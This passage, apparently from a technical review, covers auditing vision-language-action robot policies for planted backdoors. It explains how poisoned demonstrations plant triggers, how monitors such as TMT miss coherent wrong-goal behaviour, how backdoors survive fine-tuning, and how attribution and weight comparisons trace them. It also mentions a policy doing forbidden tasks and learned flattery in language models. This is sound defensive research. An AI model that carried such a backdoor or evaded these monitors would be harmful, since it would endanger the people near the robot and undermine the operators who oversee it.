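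Monitors built for other purposes may miss a backdoor. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, distinguish two common kinds of monitor. One enforces physical limits on position, speed and force, so it accepts a smooth movement that fits a battery the wrong way round. The other flags unusual internal representations and can miss a trigger that looks ordinary. They altered five demonstrations to plant backdoors in the policies of two industrial arms, with common workshop objects as triggers. In 8 to 10 of every 10 runs with the trigger in view, the arms dropped the screw or solder wire they were lifting.

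Unfamiliar tasks make monitoring harder because a robot's first request to load a dishwasher differs from the monitor's record of normal runs, just as a trigger does. *EqC* (2026), a study of robots that keep learning after deployment, notes that standard novelty detectors flag unfamiliar runs that the robot is handling competently, so people take over unnecessarily.

### How TMT works

*TMT*, published in October 2026, describes a monitor designed for unfamiliar tasks. The monitor needs access to the policy's activations and a set of trusted runs without the trigger, but it does not need an example of the trigger or a clean copy of the policy. It makes two checks each time the policy receives new images.

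The first check concerns the tokens that enter the policy's stack of layers. Let $X$ be these tokens, $N$ of them with $d$ numbers each, and let $c$ be the average of the tokens from the previous set of images. During training, TMT mixes $X$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, and a small network $f$ learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - X$ from the mixture. When the mixture contains no noise, the best prediction is $-X$, because the noise is zero on average. The score is therefore

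$$s_{\text{input}} = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

For tokens like those in the training runs, the two terms nearly cancel. A large score means that the input is unusual.

The second check concerns how the tokens change on their way through the policy. If $H_\ell$ stands for the tokens at layer $\ell$, the change from that layer to the next is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

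where $\sigma_\ell$ puts all layers on the same scale. Another network learns to predict this change from $H_\ell$ in clean runs. While the robot works, TMT compares the prediction with the actual change at one chosen layer and averages the errors of the tokens it predicted worst. A trigger may look ordinary at the input and still make the policy process the scene in an unusual way.

TMT sets both thresholds using clean runs held out of training. It uses the highest score from each run because a single alarm at any moment counts against the whole run. If each check of new images had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a run with 60 checks would have a 45% chance of at least one. For the input check, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the highest scores plus a margin for their spread. For the layer check, TMT estimates how often clean runs reach the current score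 and compares the result with a fixed cutoff. It raises an alarm if either check fails.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that raising an alarm when either of two signals appears usually causes more false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for FIPER, a monitor that combines unusual observations with uncertainty about the next actions. When FIPER required both signals, it caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successful runs. When either signal was enough, with the same type of threshold, it caught every failure but wrongly flagged 95% of successful runs.

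The layer check also requires the robot to have encountered the trigger once before, during a familiar task. TMT chooses which layer to watch only after the input check flags a run of such a task and the prediction errors across the layers confirm that something is unusual. It then picks the layer whose errors exceed the clean ones by the most. Nobody has to label the run as an attack. If the first flagged run contained a person's hand instead of the trigger, TMT might pick the layer that reacts most strongly to hands. The study does not test this.

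### Results on seven unfamiliar tasks

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT policies, each with one of three backdoors: BadVLA, which makes the arm move incoherently; GoBA, the toxic-box attack; and DropVLA, which opens the gripper. TMT learned from clean runs of three LIBERO Long tasks, and the test runs came from the other seven.

They compared it with ten other detectors, seven of which appear in the table. TrustVLA, the only one designed for VLA backdoors, looks for a small region of the image that disturbs the policy's internal uncertainty. STRIP comes from work on image classifiers and measures how much the output varies when the input changes. The others learn what normal runs look like. Deep SVDD measures how far an internal representation lies from the centre of the normal ones, and LogpZO estimates how likely an observation is. RND trains a network to imitate a second, random network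 on normal data, and treats a poor imitation as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. ReDiffuser and FIPER use the same idea.

Each entry gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, in percent. The detectors in the last column were trained on clean runs of all the tasks.

| Monitor | BadVLA, unfamiliar tasks | GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | DropVLA, unfamiliar tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
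| TMT | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0 | 95.4 / 0.6 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 18.6 / 22.2 |
| STRIP | 22.6 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 0.8 / 2.0 | 80.4 / 3.0 |
| Deep SVDD | 0 / 43.7 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 20.0 / 16.8 | 61.8 / 4.0 |
| RND | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 | 85.8 / 3.4 |
| ReDiffuser | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0 | 69.0 / 4.4 |
| LogpZO | 0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 11.6 |
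| FIPER | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0 | 69.6 / 3.8 |

TMT is clearly ahead on GoBA and DropVLA when tasks are unfamiliar. Its GoBA alarms usually came with the first images that showed the trigger, but its DropVLA alarms came an average of 5.7 sets of images after the trigger appeared. DropVLA opens the gripper almost at once, so many of these alarms would probably come after the robot had dropped its load.

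The comparison is less reliable as a ranking of the other methods, because TMT's developers adapted them to VLAs. They gave RND only the robot's own state, without camera images, and reduced FIPER to its observation score, so the FIPER row does not show how the monitor that Römer and colleagues published performs. The gap was also smaller on other policies. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the reduced FIPER caught 86.7% of GoBA runs with 8.0% false alarms, while TMT caught 87.7% with no false alarms. On VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, ReDiffuser caught 79.7% and TMT 83.3%, both with few false alarms.

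Nearly all of TMT's success on unfamiliar tasks came from the layer check. Against GoBA, that check alone caught as many runs as both checks together. The input check alone caught 0.6%, and adding it raised the false alarm rate from 7.4% to 8.6%. Choosing a layer requires a past incident, so a newly installed robot would have almost no protection against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks. On familiar tasks, the input check caught 95.4% of runs, more than the layer check's 88.8%.

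### Why a coherent attack can look ordinary

TrustVLA and ReDiffuser caught every BadVLA run but missed most GoBA runs. *TMT* suggests this is because BadVLA disrupts the robot's behaviour, while GoBA changes only the goal. Under GoBA, the arm still approaches an object, grips it and carries it somewhere, as it does in thousands of legitimate runs.

This is only part of the explanation, because the last column of the table shows that several detectors caught most GoBA runs once they had data from all the tasks. A monitor with data from the soup task can compare the arm's movement with its normal path, and carrying a box to the right departs from that path. In an unfamiliar task, the same movement could be what the user asked for.

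Deep SVDD flagged 42.9% of unfamiliar runs both with and without the toxic box. That is three sevenths, the rate it would produce by flagging every run of three tasks and no run of the other four. If that is what happened, its flags depended on the task, not on whether the box was present.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On unfamiliar GoBA tasks, RND had an AUC of 0.19 and LogpZO 0.14, meaning that both usually gave higher anomaly scores to clean runs than to runs with the toxic box. On familiar tasks, both had AUCs of at least 0.97. STRIP had an AUC of 0.94 on the unfamiliar tasks but detected only 4% of the triggered runs, because the threshold set on three familiar tasks was too high for the other seven.

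TrustVLA did little better on familiar tasks, so GoBA may not produce the internal signature that TrustVLA detects. It also flagged half of the clean runs with the GoBA policy. Unfamiliar tasks alone can't explain these false alarms, because TrustVLA raised very few with the BadVLA policy, even on unfamiliar tasks. The adaptation may have contributed. Too few clean examples could also produce such a result. When *TrustVLA* set thresholds on stored samples, the false alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean samples and 2.5% with forty.

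Monitors can miss a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal, even when it has no backdoor. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) told OpenVLA not to do a particular task, such as putting a bowl on the stove. It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs. A monitor based on uncertainty about the next action flagged 21% of these runs, and one that predicts success or failure flagged 7%.

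Another monitor compared the robot's apparent goal with its instruction. A probe used the policy's activations to estimate which of ten tasks the robot was heading for, and the monitor raised an alarm when a task the instruction did not allow looked more likely than the allowed ones. When the instruction changed mid-run, the monitor flagged 88% of runs in which the robot failed to follow the new instruction and 13% of runs in which it complied. A probe that used only the camera image and the instruction did about as well, so the method may not need access to the policy's weights. With prohibitions, however, the monitor did no better than a search for the word "not".

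Srivastava and Aqlan did not test backdoors, and moving a toxic box is not one of the ten tasks their probe can recognise. A monitor of this kind would also need the response table, because without it the monitor would count an arm that rightly stopped for a hand as disobeying its instruction.

### An easier test on a real arm

The TMT paper also tests GoBA on a real arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, with an aubergine as the trigger. In one example, the user asks the arm to put a carrot in a pot, but it picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace.

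After training on two tasks, TMT caught every triggered run of two others, with no false alarms. RND did equally well without camera images, so it must have detected the attack from the state of the arm alone. Because RND caught almost nothing on unfamiliar tasks in simulation, the attack on the real arm was probably much easier to detect than the simulated one. Three other detectors also caught every triggered run but flagged between 17% and 67% of the clean ones, while TrustVLA caught no triggered runs.

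### How many alarms would be real

The value of an alarm depends on how often the trigger appears. If a share $p$ of runs contains the trigger, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains the toxic box. In 100,000 runs of unfamiliar tasks, TMT would catch about 83 of the 100 triggered runs and wrongly flag about 8,560 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. In the same number of runs of familiar tasks, it would catch about 95 and wrongly flag about 600, so about 14% of its alarms would be real. For a kitchen robot that does 500 runs a day, that means about three false alarms a day on familiar tasks and about 43 on unfamiliar ones, enough that staff would probably stop taking the monitor seriously within a week.

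For half the alarms on unfamiliar tasks to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% without the monitor missing more triggers. Showing such a low rate at 95% confidence would take about 3,600 clean runs without an alarm. The real-arm test had only about 60 clean runs, and no alarms in 60 runs is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 5%. At that rate, only 2% of alarms would be real even if the monitor caught every trigger.

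These sums assume that the policy has the backdoor. If it doesn't, every alarm is false.

An alarm is still a reason to investigate. On unfamiliar GoBA tasks, one TMT alarm multiplies the odds that the trigger is present by about 10, compared with about 160 on familiar tasks. Repeated alarms in the same unfamiliar task add little evidence, because a task strange enough to cause one false alarm will probably cause more. If the same object is present during alarms in several tasks, the auditor has a better reason to test it in paired rollouts.

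### Objects that should change behaviour

*TMT* defines a benign run as one without the trigger, whether or not the robot completes its task. The seven unfamiliar tasks include new objects and movements, but the test does not deliberately add anything that should make the robot change course, such as a hand near the gripper or a striped marker on the bench. The false alarm rates therefore don't show how the monitor behaves when a policy responds properly to something new.

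The industrial study by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues leaves the same gap. Their defence looks for suspicious regions away from the task's objects and covers them before the policy acts. With it, the robot sorted the screws correctly in all five triggered runs, but they report no test with harmless new objects. The defence might also cover a person's hand at the edge of the bench, since the hand would lie away from the task's objects too.

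Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) come closer in *SAFECAST*, although their monitor predicts task failures rather than backdoors. In the runs used to train the monitor and set its thresholds, they included irrelevant objects and reworded instructions. This helped the monitor separate failures from successes in all four of their settings. For OpenVLA in simulation, the area under the curve across the thresholds they tried rose from 0.59 to 0.80. But in the simulated scenes, they chose added objects that would not change the task or block the arm. These objects cover only the last row of the response table, where nothing should change, and not the rows for people, obstacles and markers.

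The most thorough controls come from outside robotics. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) studies agents that operate a phone from screenshots. Its monitor first picks out screens that put the agent in an unusual internal state. It then changes the instruction and, separately, blurs parts of the screen, measuring how far the internal state moves each time. On a triggered screen, the instruction affects that state less than it does on an equally unusual clean screen, or one region of the screen affects it more. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of triggered steps across five attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean steps.

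Kou and colleagues then tested what else would make the monitor raise an alarm. The alarm rate was generally about 1% when an agent did not follow a trigger because it had no backdoor or had a different one. Six harmless changes to the screen had no noticeable effect. But the monitor flagged about one in seven of the clean screens that the first step had picked out as unusual. The researchers acknowledge that an input will raise an alarm if it changes the agent's internal state the way a trigger does, whether or not there is a backdoor.

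A hand near a gripper may well set off the monitor, because it should override the user's instruction. Fang and colleagues found that clean VLAs also ignore their instructions in favour of familiar objects, which could set off the monitor as well.

No published study appears to have tested a backdoor monitor on a robot that meets a new object and properly changes its behaviour. Such a test would use unfamiliar tasks and add objects from the response table, including some that should change nothing, such as a new mug. It would also have to check that the policy responded properly, since many clean policies don't. Runs with a proper response need their own false alarm rate. If a person comes near the arm in 1% of clean runs and the monitor flags all of them, these alarms add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

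Adding runs with people and markers to the calibration data should reduce these alarms. It could also raise the threshold enough for a weaker trigger to go undetected, so the tester would have to measure the detection rate again.

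## Tracing a response to its training data

A response is planted if someone deliberately trained it into the policy. Rollouts and activations show what the policy does now, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the response got there. An auditor with access to records of the data and training runs can look for direct evidence, such as the demonstrations that taught the arm to move the toxic box and who recorded them.

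### The toxic box in the data

Zhou and colleagues made their poisoned data the same way as LIBERO's ordinary data. Besides LIBERO's 50 demonstrations of each task, they recorded 12 in which a person steered the simulated arm to the box and put the box down on the right. They left the task's written instruction unchanged. A poisoned share of 10% means five or six of these demonstrations per task, or about 56 in a suite of ten tasks.

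An auditor who suspects the box should first find every demonstration that contains it. Object-recognition software can first search the recorded images, and a person can then check the results. The search has to cover every camera and the whole recording, because an object may appear only in the wrist camera's view or only halfway through.

The auditor then compares what the arm does with and without the box. With six poisoned demonstrations, the soup task would look like this:

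| Demonstrations of the soup task | Soup goes into the basket | Box goes to the right |
|---|---|---|
| No box in the scene | 50 | 0 |
| Box in the scene | 0 | 6 |

If six of the 56 demonstrations had gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the box, the chance that they would be exactly the six with a box in them is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{56}{6}} = \frac{1}{32{,}468{,}436}$$

The next check is whether the recorded actions match the instruction. Here the instruction is to get soup, but the arm moves a box. In the red mug example, where a clean policy reaches for any red mug, the arm fetched the mug as instructed in every demonstration, but there were too many of these demonstrations. Honest datasets also contain mismatches, because people pick up the wrong item or attach the wrong text to a recording, but these mistakes probably vary. The project page of Zhou and colleagues shows that in the poisoned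 data, the arm takes the same box to the same side even when the instruction is to open a drawer.

Some attacks leave a less obvious mismatch. In the DropVLA example that *TMT* illustrates, the arm approaches an object that belongs to the task, and the task fails only because the gripper opens. A demonstration like that could be mistaken for a clumsy one. The auditor would have to notice that the gripper always opens just after the same thing comes into view.

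The operator's striped marker also produces a mismatch, since the instruction asks for soup and the recorded arm stops. To tell it from an attack, the auditor has to see who contributed the demonstrations and when. The marker's demonstrations should have a request, a date and a name on record. A batch of toxic-box recordings that nobody asked for would need explaining. Zhou and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset online. If the original release is still available, counting demonstrations may be enough to expose such a copy, because LIBERO should have exactly 50 per task. Comparing file hashes with those of the original would also catch an attacker who had replaced demonstrations instead of adding them.

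Finally, if the budget allows, the auditor retrains the policy without the suspect demonstrations and repeats the paired rollouts. As a control, the auditor trains a second policy with the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations removed instead. If the arm leaves the box alone only when the suspect demonstrations are removed, those demonstrations caused the response.

If the response survives retraining without the suspect demonstrations, the auditor may have missed some of the poisoned ones. The attack still worked in every task when the poisoned share was 2%, about ten demonstrations per suite, so removing 46 of the 56 poisoned demonstrations would probably leave a working backdoor. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in image classifiers whose triggers were everyday objects. One detector found about 65% of the poisoned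 images, but removing everything it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

### Searching for the strongest feature

This procedure needs a suspected object to start from. The method that Khaddaj and colleagues built on their strongest-feature assumption does not. They define the support of a feature as the set of training examples that have it, so the support of the toxic box would be its 56 demonstrations. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well a model does, on average, on unseen examples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

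$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. A few extra pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a classifier's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while extra pictures with grass in them change little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally large support.

Nobody can list every feature, so the method measures how training examples affect one another. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small classifiers, each on a random part of a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10, usually half. For every image $z$ they then fitted weights such that

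$$\text{output on } z \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

where $S'$ is the set of images a classifier was trained on, and $w_{z,i}$ is the effect on $z$ of including image $i$. Poisoned images should help one another, because they all teach the same link between trigger and label. The method therefore looks for a group of images with large weights on each other. An exact search would take too long, so it runs an approximate one 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scores each image by how often it lands in the group. It removes the top-scoring images, usually 10% of the data, and trains a new classifier on the rest.

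In tests on eight attacks, the original classifiers labelled between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After removal and retraining, the classifiers labelled 83% to 85% correctly for every attack, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% on one that kept all labels correct.

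These results support using the method to clean a dataset much more than using it to accuse anyone of poisoning one. In three of the tests, the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the images and the method removed 10%, so at least 85% of the images it removed were not poisoned.

The assumption failed in one of the eight settings. So many images carried the trigger that a classifier trained on half the data had already learnt it fully, and adding another such image made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero and separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven settings. Training the classifiers on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99.

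The same effect would determine how the method treats legitimate objects in robot data. If people appear in thousands of demonstrations, one more adds little, and the search might miss them however strongly the robot reacts to a person. A striped marker that appears in 56 demonstrations is harder to handle because it has the same support as the toxic box and could easily be the stronger feature. An operator who deleted the top-scoring group might then remove the legitimate stopping behavior and leave the attack in place. It would be safer to check what the members of each group have in common and compare that with the response table.

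### Attribution for robot policies

Training 100,000 VLAs is infeasible. Influence functions attribute behaviour to data with less compute, because they need only one trained policy. They estimate how that policy's behaviour would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted them to robots, where the outcome depends on a long series of actions. They compare each step of a rollout, $(s', a')$, with each step of a demonstration, $(s, a)$. The influence $I$ estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated step would raise the probability of the action in the rollout. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

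$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_j)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_j}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

for $m$ rollouts $\tau_j$ of $H$ steps each, where $R$ is 1 for a success and $-1$ for a failure. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in failed rollouts get low scores.

One of CUPID's tests on a real arm comes close to an audit. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways if the book was uncovered and upwards if another book lay on top. In the training data, the sideways pull mostly occurred in front of a white background. With a white background, the policy therefore often pulled sideways even when there was a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. CUPID traced the failures to the sideways pulls with a white background. Filtering the data by its scores and retraining raised success to 84%. Another method, which learns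 to tell successful runs from failed ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book. An auditor who looks only at which objects are present when a robot fails could make the same mistake.

To trace why the arm moves the toxic box, the auditor could set $R$ to 1 when it does and 0 otherwise. The demonstrations that made this movement more likely would then get the highest scores. About 25 rollouts were enough for the real-robot tests in *CUPID*, and 50 to 100 for the most complicated simulated task.

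The computation takes about as long as training the policy, and the first version worked on small policies trained for one task. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on 50 simulated tasks at once, with 2,500 demonstrations. Compressing the calculation cut it from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 25.7. On six real tasks, dropping the worst-scoring third of the data raised average success from 60% to 68%, while dropping a random third lowered it to 50%. With 150 trials per policy, the gain from 60% to 68% could be chance, but the gap between 68% and 50% is too large to be chance.

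The compression keeps only the main directions in which the training examples push the policy. This is reasonable for finding data that help or harm overall performance. But if a backdoor depends on a few demonstrations, they might push the policy in a direction that the compression discards. *ATHENA* does not test this.

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates, without rollouts, how each part of a large dataset affects a policy's ability to reproduce a handful of held-out demonstrations. An auditor could use recordings of the arm moving the box as the held-out set. The highest- and lowest-scoring data in the paper usually looked alike, often with the same robot. Similar images can come with very different actions, so an auditor who only scrolls through pictures will miss much of what matters. The estimate takes several times as much compute as training a policy on all the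 data.

None of these three studies looked for a planted trigger, and the method could work poorly on poisoned data. *TUCO* (2026), which uses influence functions to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots, describes these functions as local estimates based on a small change in one example's weight. If 56 demonstrations all teach the arm to move the box, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get an unremarkable score. Scoring demonstrations in groups should help. Dass and colleagues already group robot data by trajectory or part of a trajectory because scores for single examples are too noisy, and an auditor could also group the data by contributor or upload date.

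Attribution is less well tested for policies that keep learning from their own rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of this kind of training, notes that researchers have mostly evaluated gradient-based attribution on fixed datasets. It also cites a finding that language models' tendency to flatter users was spread so widely through the training data that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data. A habit like reaching for red mugs might be spread in the same way, while a deliberately added response should depend on a small batch of data. But concentration in one batch would not distinguish an attack from the operator's striped marker.

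### Using co-occurrence to list objects worth testing

Attribution starts from a response the auditor has already seen, whereas a search for objects that often occur together can begin with only the training data.

Wenger and colleagues wanted to study physical triggers without photographing thousands of scenes. They realised that public image collections already contain many pictures of, for example, jeans beside a guitar, a motorcycle or a skateboard. Changing the labels of those pictures turns jeans into a trigger for a model trained on them.

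To find candidates, they treat a collection of pictures as a network in which each point is a kind of object and each line records how many pictures contain both objects. They remove the weakest lines, then use standard measures of centrality to pick out objects with many strong connections. They choose a set of each object's neighbours that seldom appear together, so that the classifier does not learn the wrong association. The search found jeans, chairs and wheels in one collection, and jeans, doormats and chain-link fences in another. In the first collection, the resulting classifiers labelled 72% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 79% without a backdoor, and gave the attacker's label to 68% of pictures with the trigger.

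The photographs needed new labels before they could plant anything. In robot demonstrations, the recorded action takes the place of the label, and an object may already occur mostly with one action. An auditor can therefore add actions to the network and calculate, for each object $o$ and action $b$,

$$\text{lift}(o,b) = \frac{P(b \mid o)}{P(b)}$$

A lift of 1 means that the object and the action are unrelated. In a LIBERO suite with 56 poisoned demonstrations out of 556, the arm carries the box to the right in 10% of all demonstrations and in 100% of those that contain the box, so the lift is about 10. A high lift between a mug and grasping it is normal when the instruction asks for the mug. Objects whose lift stays high whatever the instruction are the most worth testing in paired rollouts.

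The search needs some changes for an audit. Wenger and colleagues left out hands, eyes and other human triggers because people would set them off by accident, but an auditor should include them and check them against the rows for people in the response table. They also required at least 50 pictures of the trigger with each class, whereas the toxic box appears in only five or six demonstrations per task. The results also depend on how well someone has labelled the objects, since a watch can't appear in the list if nobody has labelled wristwatches.

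Other conditions need their own entries. In the attack by Guo and colleagues, the trigger is the arm's pose, and the attacker changes the recorded state and actions of selected examples. A search for objects would miss this trigger, but one that also grouped the joint angles might find it. Checking whether the recorded movements match the video could also help, since someone who edits the numbers may leave the images unchanged. That check would not help with the toxic box, because a person did steer the arm to it.

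### Pooled datasets and careless demonstrators

Suppliers often withhold their training data, and an auditor who has it may still not know where it came from. An object that appears in only one group of recordings would look suspicious in a single company's data, for example, but it is normal in Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories, each with its own benches and clutter. The auditor should compare recordings that contain the object with recordings from the same laboratory that don't.

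A response may also come from demonstrations recorded on other robots in other settings. When Dass and colleagues selected data from this collection for a Tiago, a robot the collection does not include, the most useful demonstrations came from several datasets with different robots and quite different scenes. An auditor who searched only recordings of similar robots could miss the demonstrations responsible for a response.

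Even complete records may not reveal intent. Suppose a laboratory keeps a box of chemicals on the bench, and its staff have the arm clear the box before each task. If the software saves the clearing movement as the demonstration and attaches the day's instruction, the result is the same as the poisoned data, in which the text asks for soup and the arm moves a box. The auditor could prove that these recordings caused the response, and name the person who made them, without knowing whether that person meant any harm. The auditor might be able to find out from messages, work orders and access logs.

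### Backdoors that arrive with the base model

Operators usually fine-tune a downloaded base VLA on their own demonstrations, so a backdoor may already be in the weights when they start. In that case, their own data can pass every check above.

Fine-tuning on clean data does not necessarily erase such a backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show this in *Inject Once Survive Later* with INFUSE, one of the two attacks in the main TrustVLA tests. After clean fine-tuning, an OpenVLA model backdoored with INFUSE still had an average attack success rate of 95.3% on LIBERO by BadVLA's formula, while the rate for the BadVLA attack fell to 31.7%. On a real arm, INFUSE averaged 79.8%. In one real task, knocking over an object, the robot succeeded in 44% of trials without the trigger and 8% with it.

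Fine-tuning leaves much of a VLA nearly unchanged. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the robot's own state and produce its actions. A response stored in the image and language parts can therefore remain after the operator's fine-tuning.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues also tried a defence that examines changes in the weights and resets suspicious parts of the network. Resetting up to 20% of the parts lowered the attack success rate only to 90.4%. They suggest that future defences could look for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. However, this alone would be weak evidence of a planted trigger, because these parts barely change in clean models either.

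A comparison between the operator's final policy and the base model cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain. The auditor needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the suspected tampering. One measure that Zhou, Wei and colleagues use is the average change per weight. For a part of the network with $N$ weights, which are $u_1, \dots, u_N$ in the trusted copy and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ in the supplied one, it is

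$$D = \frac{|v_1-u_1| + |v_2-u_2| + \dots + |v_N-u_N|}{N}$$

If $D$ is zero for every part, nobody has altered the weights since the trusted copy was made. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the changes with the supplier's account of the training. A supplier who reports retraining only the part that produces actions should have to explain a change in the part that processes images. A change alone is not evidence of an attack, because all training alters weights.

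The auditor can also restore the trusted version of one part at a time and repeat the paired rollouts. If restoring the image-processing part stops the arm from going for the box, and the arm still does its ordinary tasks, the later changes to that part were necessary for the response. The ordinary tasks are an important control because parts from different checkpoints may not work together.

An auditor who has a series of checkpoints can also find when the response first appeared. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint with and without the object, then searches the earlier half if the response is present and the later half if it isn't. If the response persists once it has appeared, four rounds are enough to find where it starts among 16 checkpoints. The training log for the interval just before that checkpoint should show which data was used and who started the run. If even the oldest checkpoint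 moves the box, the auditor has to ask whoever supplied the earlier model.

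## Weighing the evidence and choosing a remedy

By now the auditor may have paired rollouts, internal measurements and a batch of suspect demonstrations. The auditor has to use this evidence to decide both whether the response is appropriate and whether someone planted it, and can be certain of one answer while still unsure of the other.

The response table determines whether a response is appropriate. In the canteen kitchen, the rule is to stop, call staff and leave the container alone, so an arm that picks up the toxic box has responded inappropriately, whatever the training data contains. Whether someone planted that response has to be stated as a probability, because the evidence for planting is mostly indirect.

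### A worked example with the toxic box

Suppose an operator has downloaded a policy from a little-known publisher. "Planted" here means someone deliberately taught the policy a response without telling the operator. The alternative includes honest accidents, such as a laboratory saving its box-clearing movements as demonstrations. Every number in this example is illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured how many published robot policies contain backdoors.

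| Evidence (all figures illustrative) | Probability if planted | Probability if not planted | Likelihood ratio | Odds of planting | Probability of planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | | | | 0.01 | 1% |
| Paired scenes: the arm carries the box to the right in 19 of 20 runs, whatever the instruction | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Internal evidence: the features behind this response play no part in responses to other poisons | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
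| Data trace: 56 demonstrations from one account, which nobody requested | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 22.5 | 96% |

Each row multiplies the odds above it by its likelihood ratio. The figures for the paired scenes cover the auditor's whole search of 500 objects. The 0.6 is well below 1 because a planted trigger may not be among those objects. The 0.02 is higher than it would be for the box alone, since a clean policy could react strangely to any of them. The data trace gets only 0.5 because a backdoor may have arrived with the base model and left no trace in the operator's data.

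The internal evidence adds little because it depends on the behaviour. If $B$ is the behaviour and $I$ the internal evidence, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(B, I \mid \text{planted})}{P(B, I \mid \text{not planted})} = \frac{P(B \mid \text{planted})}{P(B \mid \text{not planted})} \times \frac{P(I \mid B, \text{planted})}{P(I \mid B, \text{not planted})}$$

The last fraction compares only policies that already move the box. Each must have some internal cause for this behavior, and an accidental habit can easily have its own features too.

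If an auditor compares all backdoored policies with all clean ones, the internal evidence turns up in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the backdoored policies and 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of the clean ones, a ratio of 45. That ratio already includes the behaviour, since a policy that ignores the box has no box response to examine. Multiplying it by the 30 from the paired scenes counts the behaviour twice and gives a probability of 93% before anyone has examined the training data. Multiplying the ratios from two detectors that both look for unusual attention causes the same problem.

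The answer also depends heavily on the inputs. If the model came from a trusted team, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the same evidence would give only 18%. Someone defending the publisher could argue for ratios of 10, 1 and 10, which give 50%. The auditor should therefore report a range and say which input matters most.

### When the supplier withholds the data

Without the data trace, the probability in the example stays at 31%. A supplier's refusal to share data may raise it a little. If 95% of dishonest suppliers and 70% of honest ones would refuse, it rises to 38%. If the contract promised access, and perhaps 80% of dishonest suppliers but only 10% of honest ones would still refuse, it rises to 78%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why an operator should ask for access to the data before buying.

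If full access turned up no suspicious batch, the probability would fall from 31% to about 19%. That would not clear the supplier, because the base model might contain a backdoor. In all these cases, the arm still breaks the rule about toxic labels.

### A robot that stops for a hard hat

Suppose an arm in a warehouse stops whenever a hard hat is in view, in 19 of 20 paired runs and under every instruction. This behavior is as striking as the response to the box, but it has an innocent explanation. Everyone at the site wears a hard hat, and the people who recorded the demonstrations stopped the arm when a colleague came close. If a clean policy from this site had a 30% chance of behaving this way and a backdoored one had a 60% chance, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. With the same illustrative prior of 1%, the probability that the behavior was planted would rise to about 2%.

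Deciding whether stopping is appropriate takes more tests. The arm is right to stop for a person in a hard hat within the safety distance, but stopping for an empty hat on a distant shelf is a nuisance and fails the criterion in the table's last row. The most important test is a visitor without a hat. If the arm keeps moving, the policy has learned to recognise hats instead of people, which is a serious fault that no attacker caused. The operator should then add demonstrations with bareheaded people rather than train the arm to ignore hats, which would remove the only protection it has learned.

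### Which decisions need which verdict

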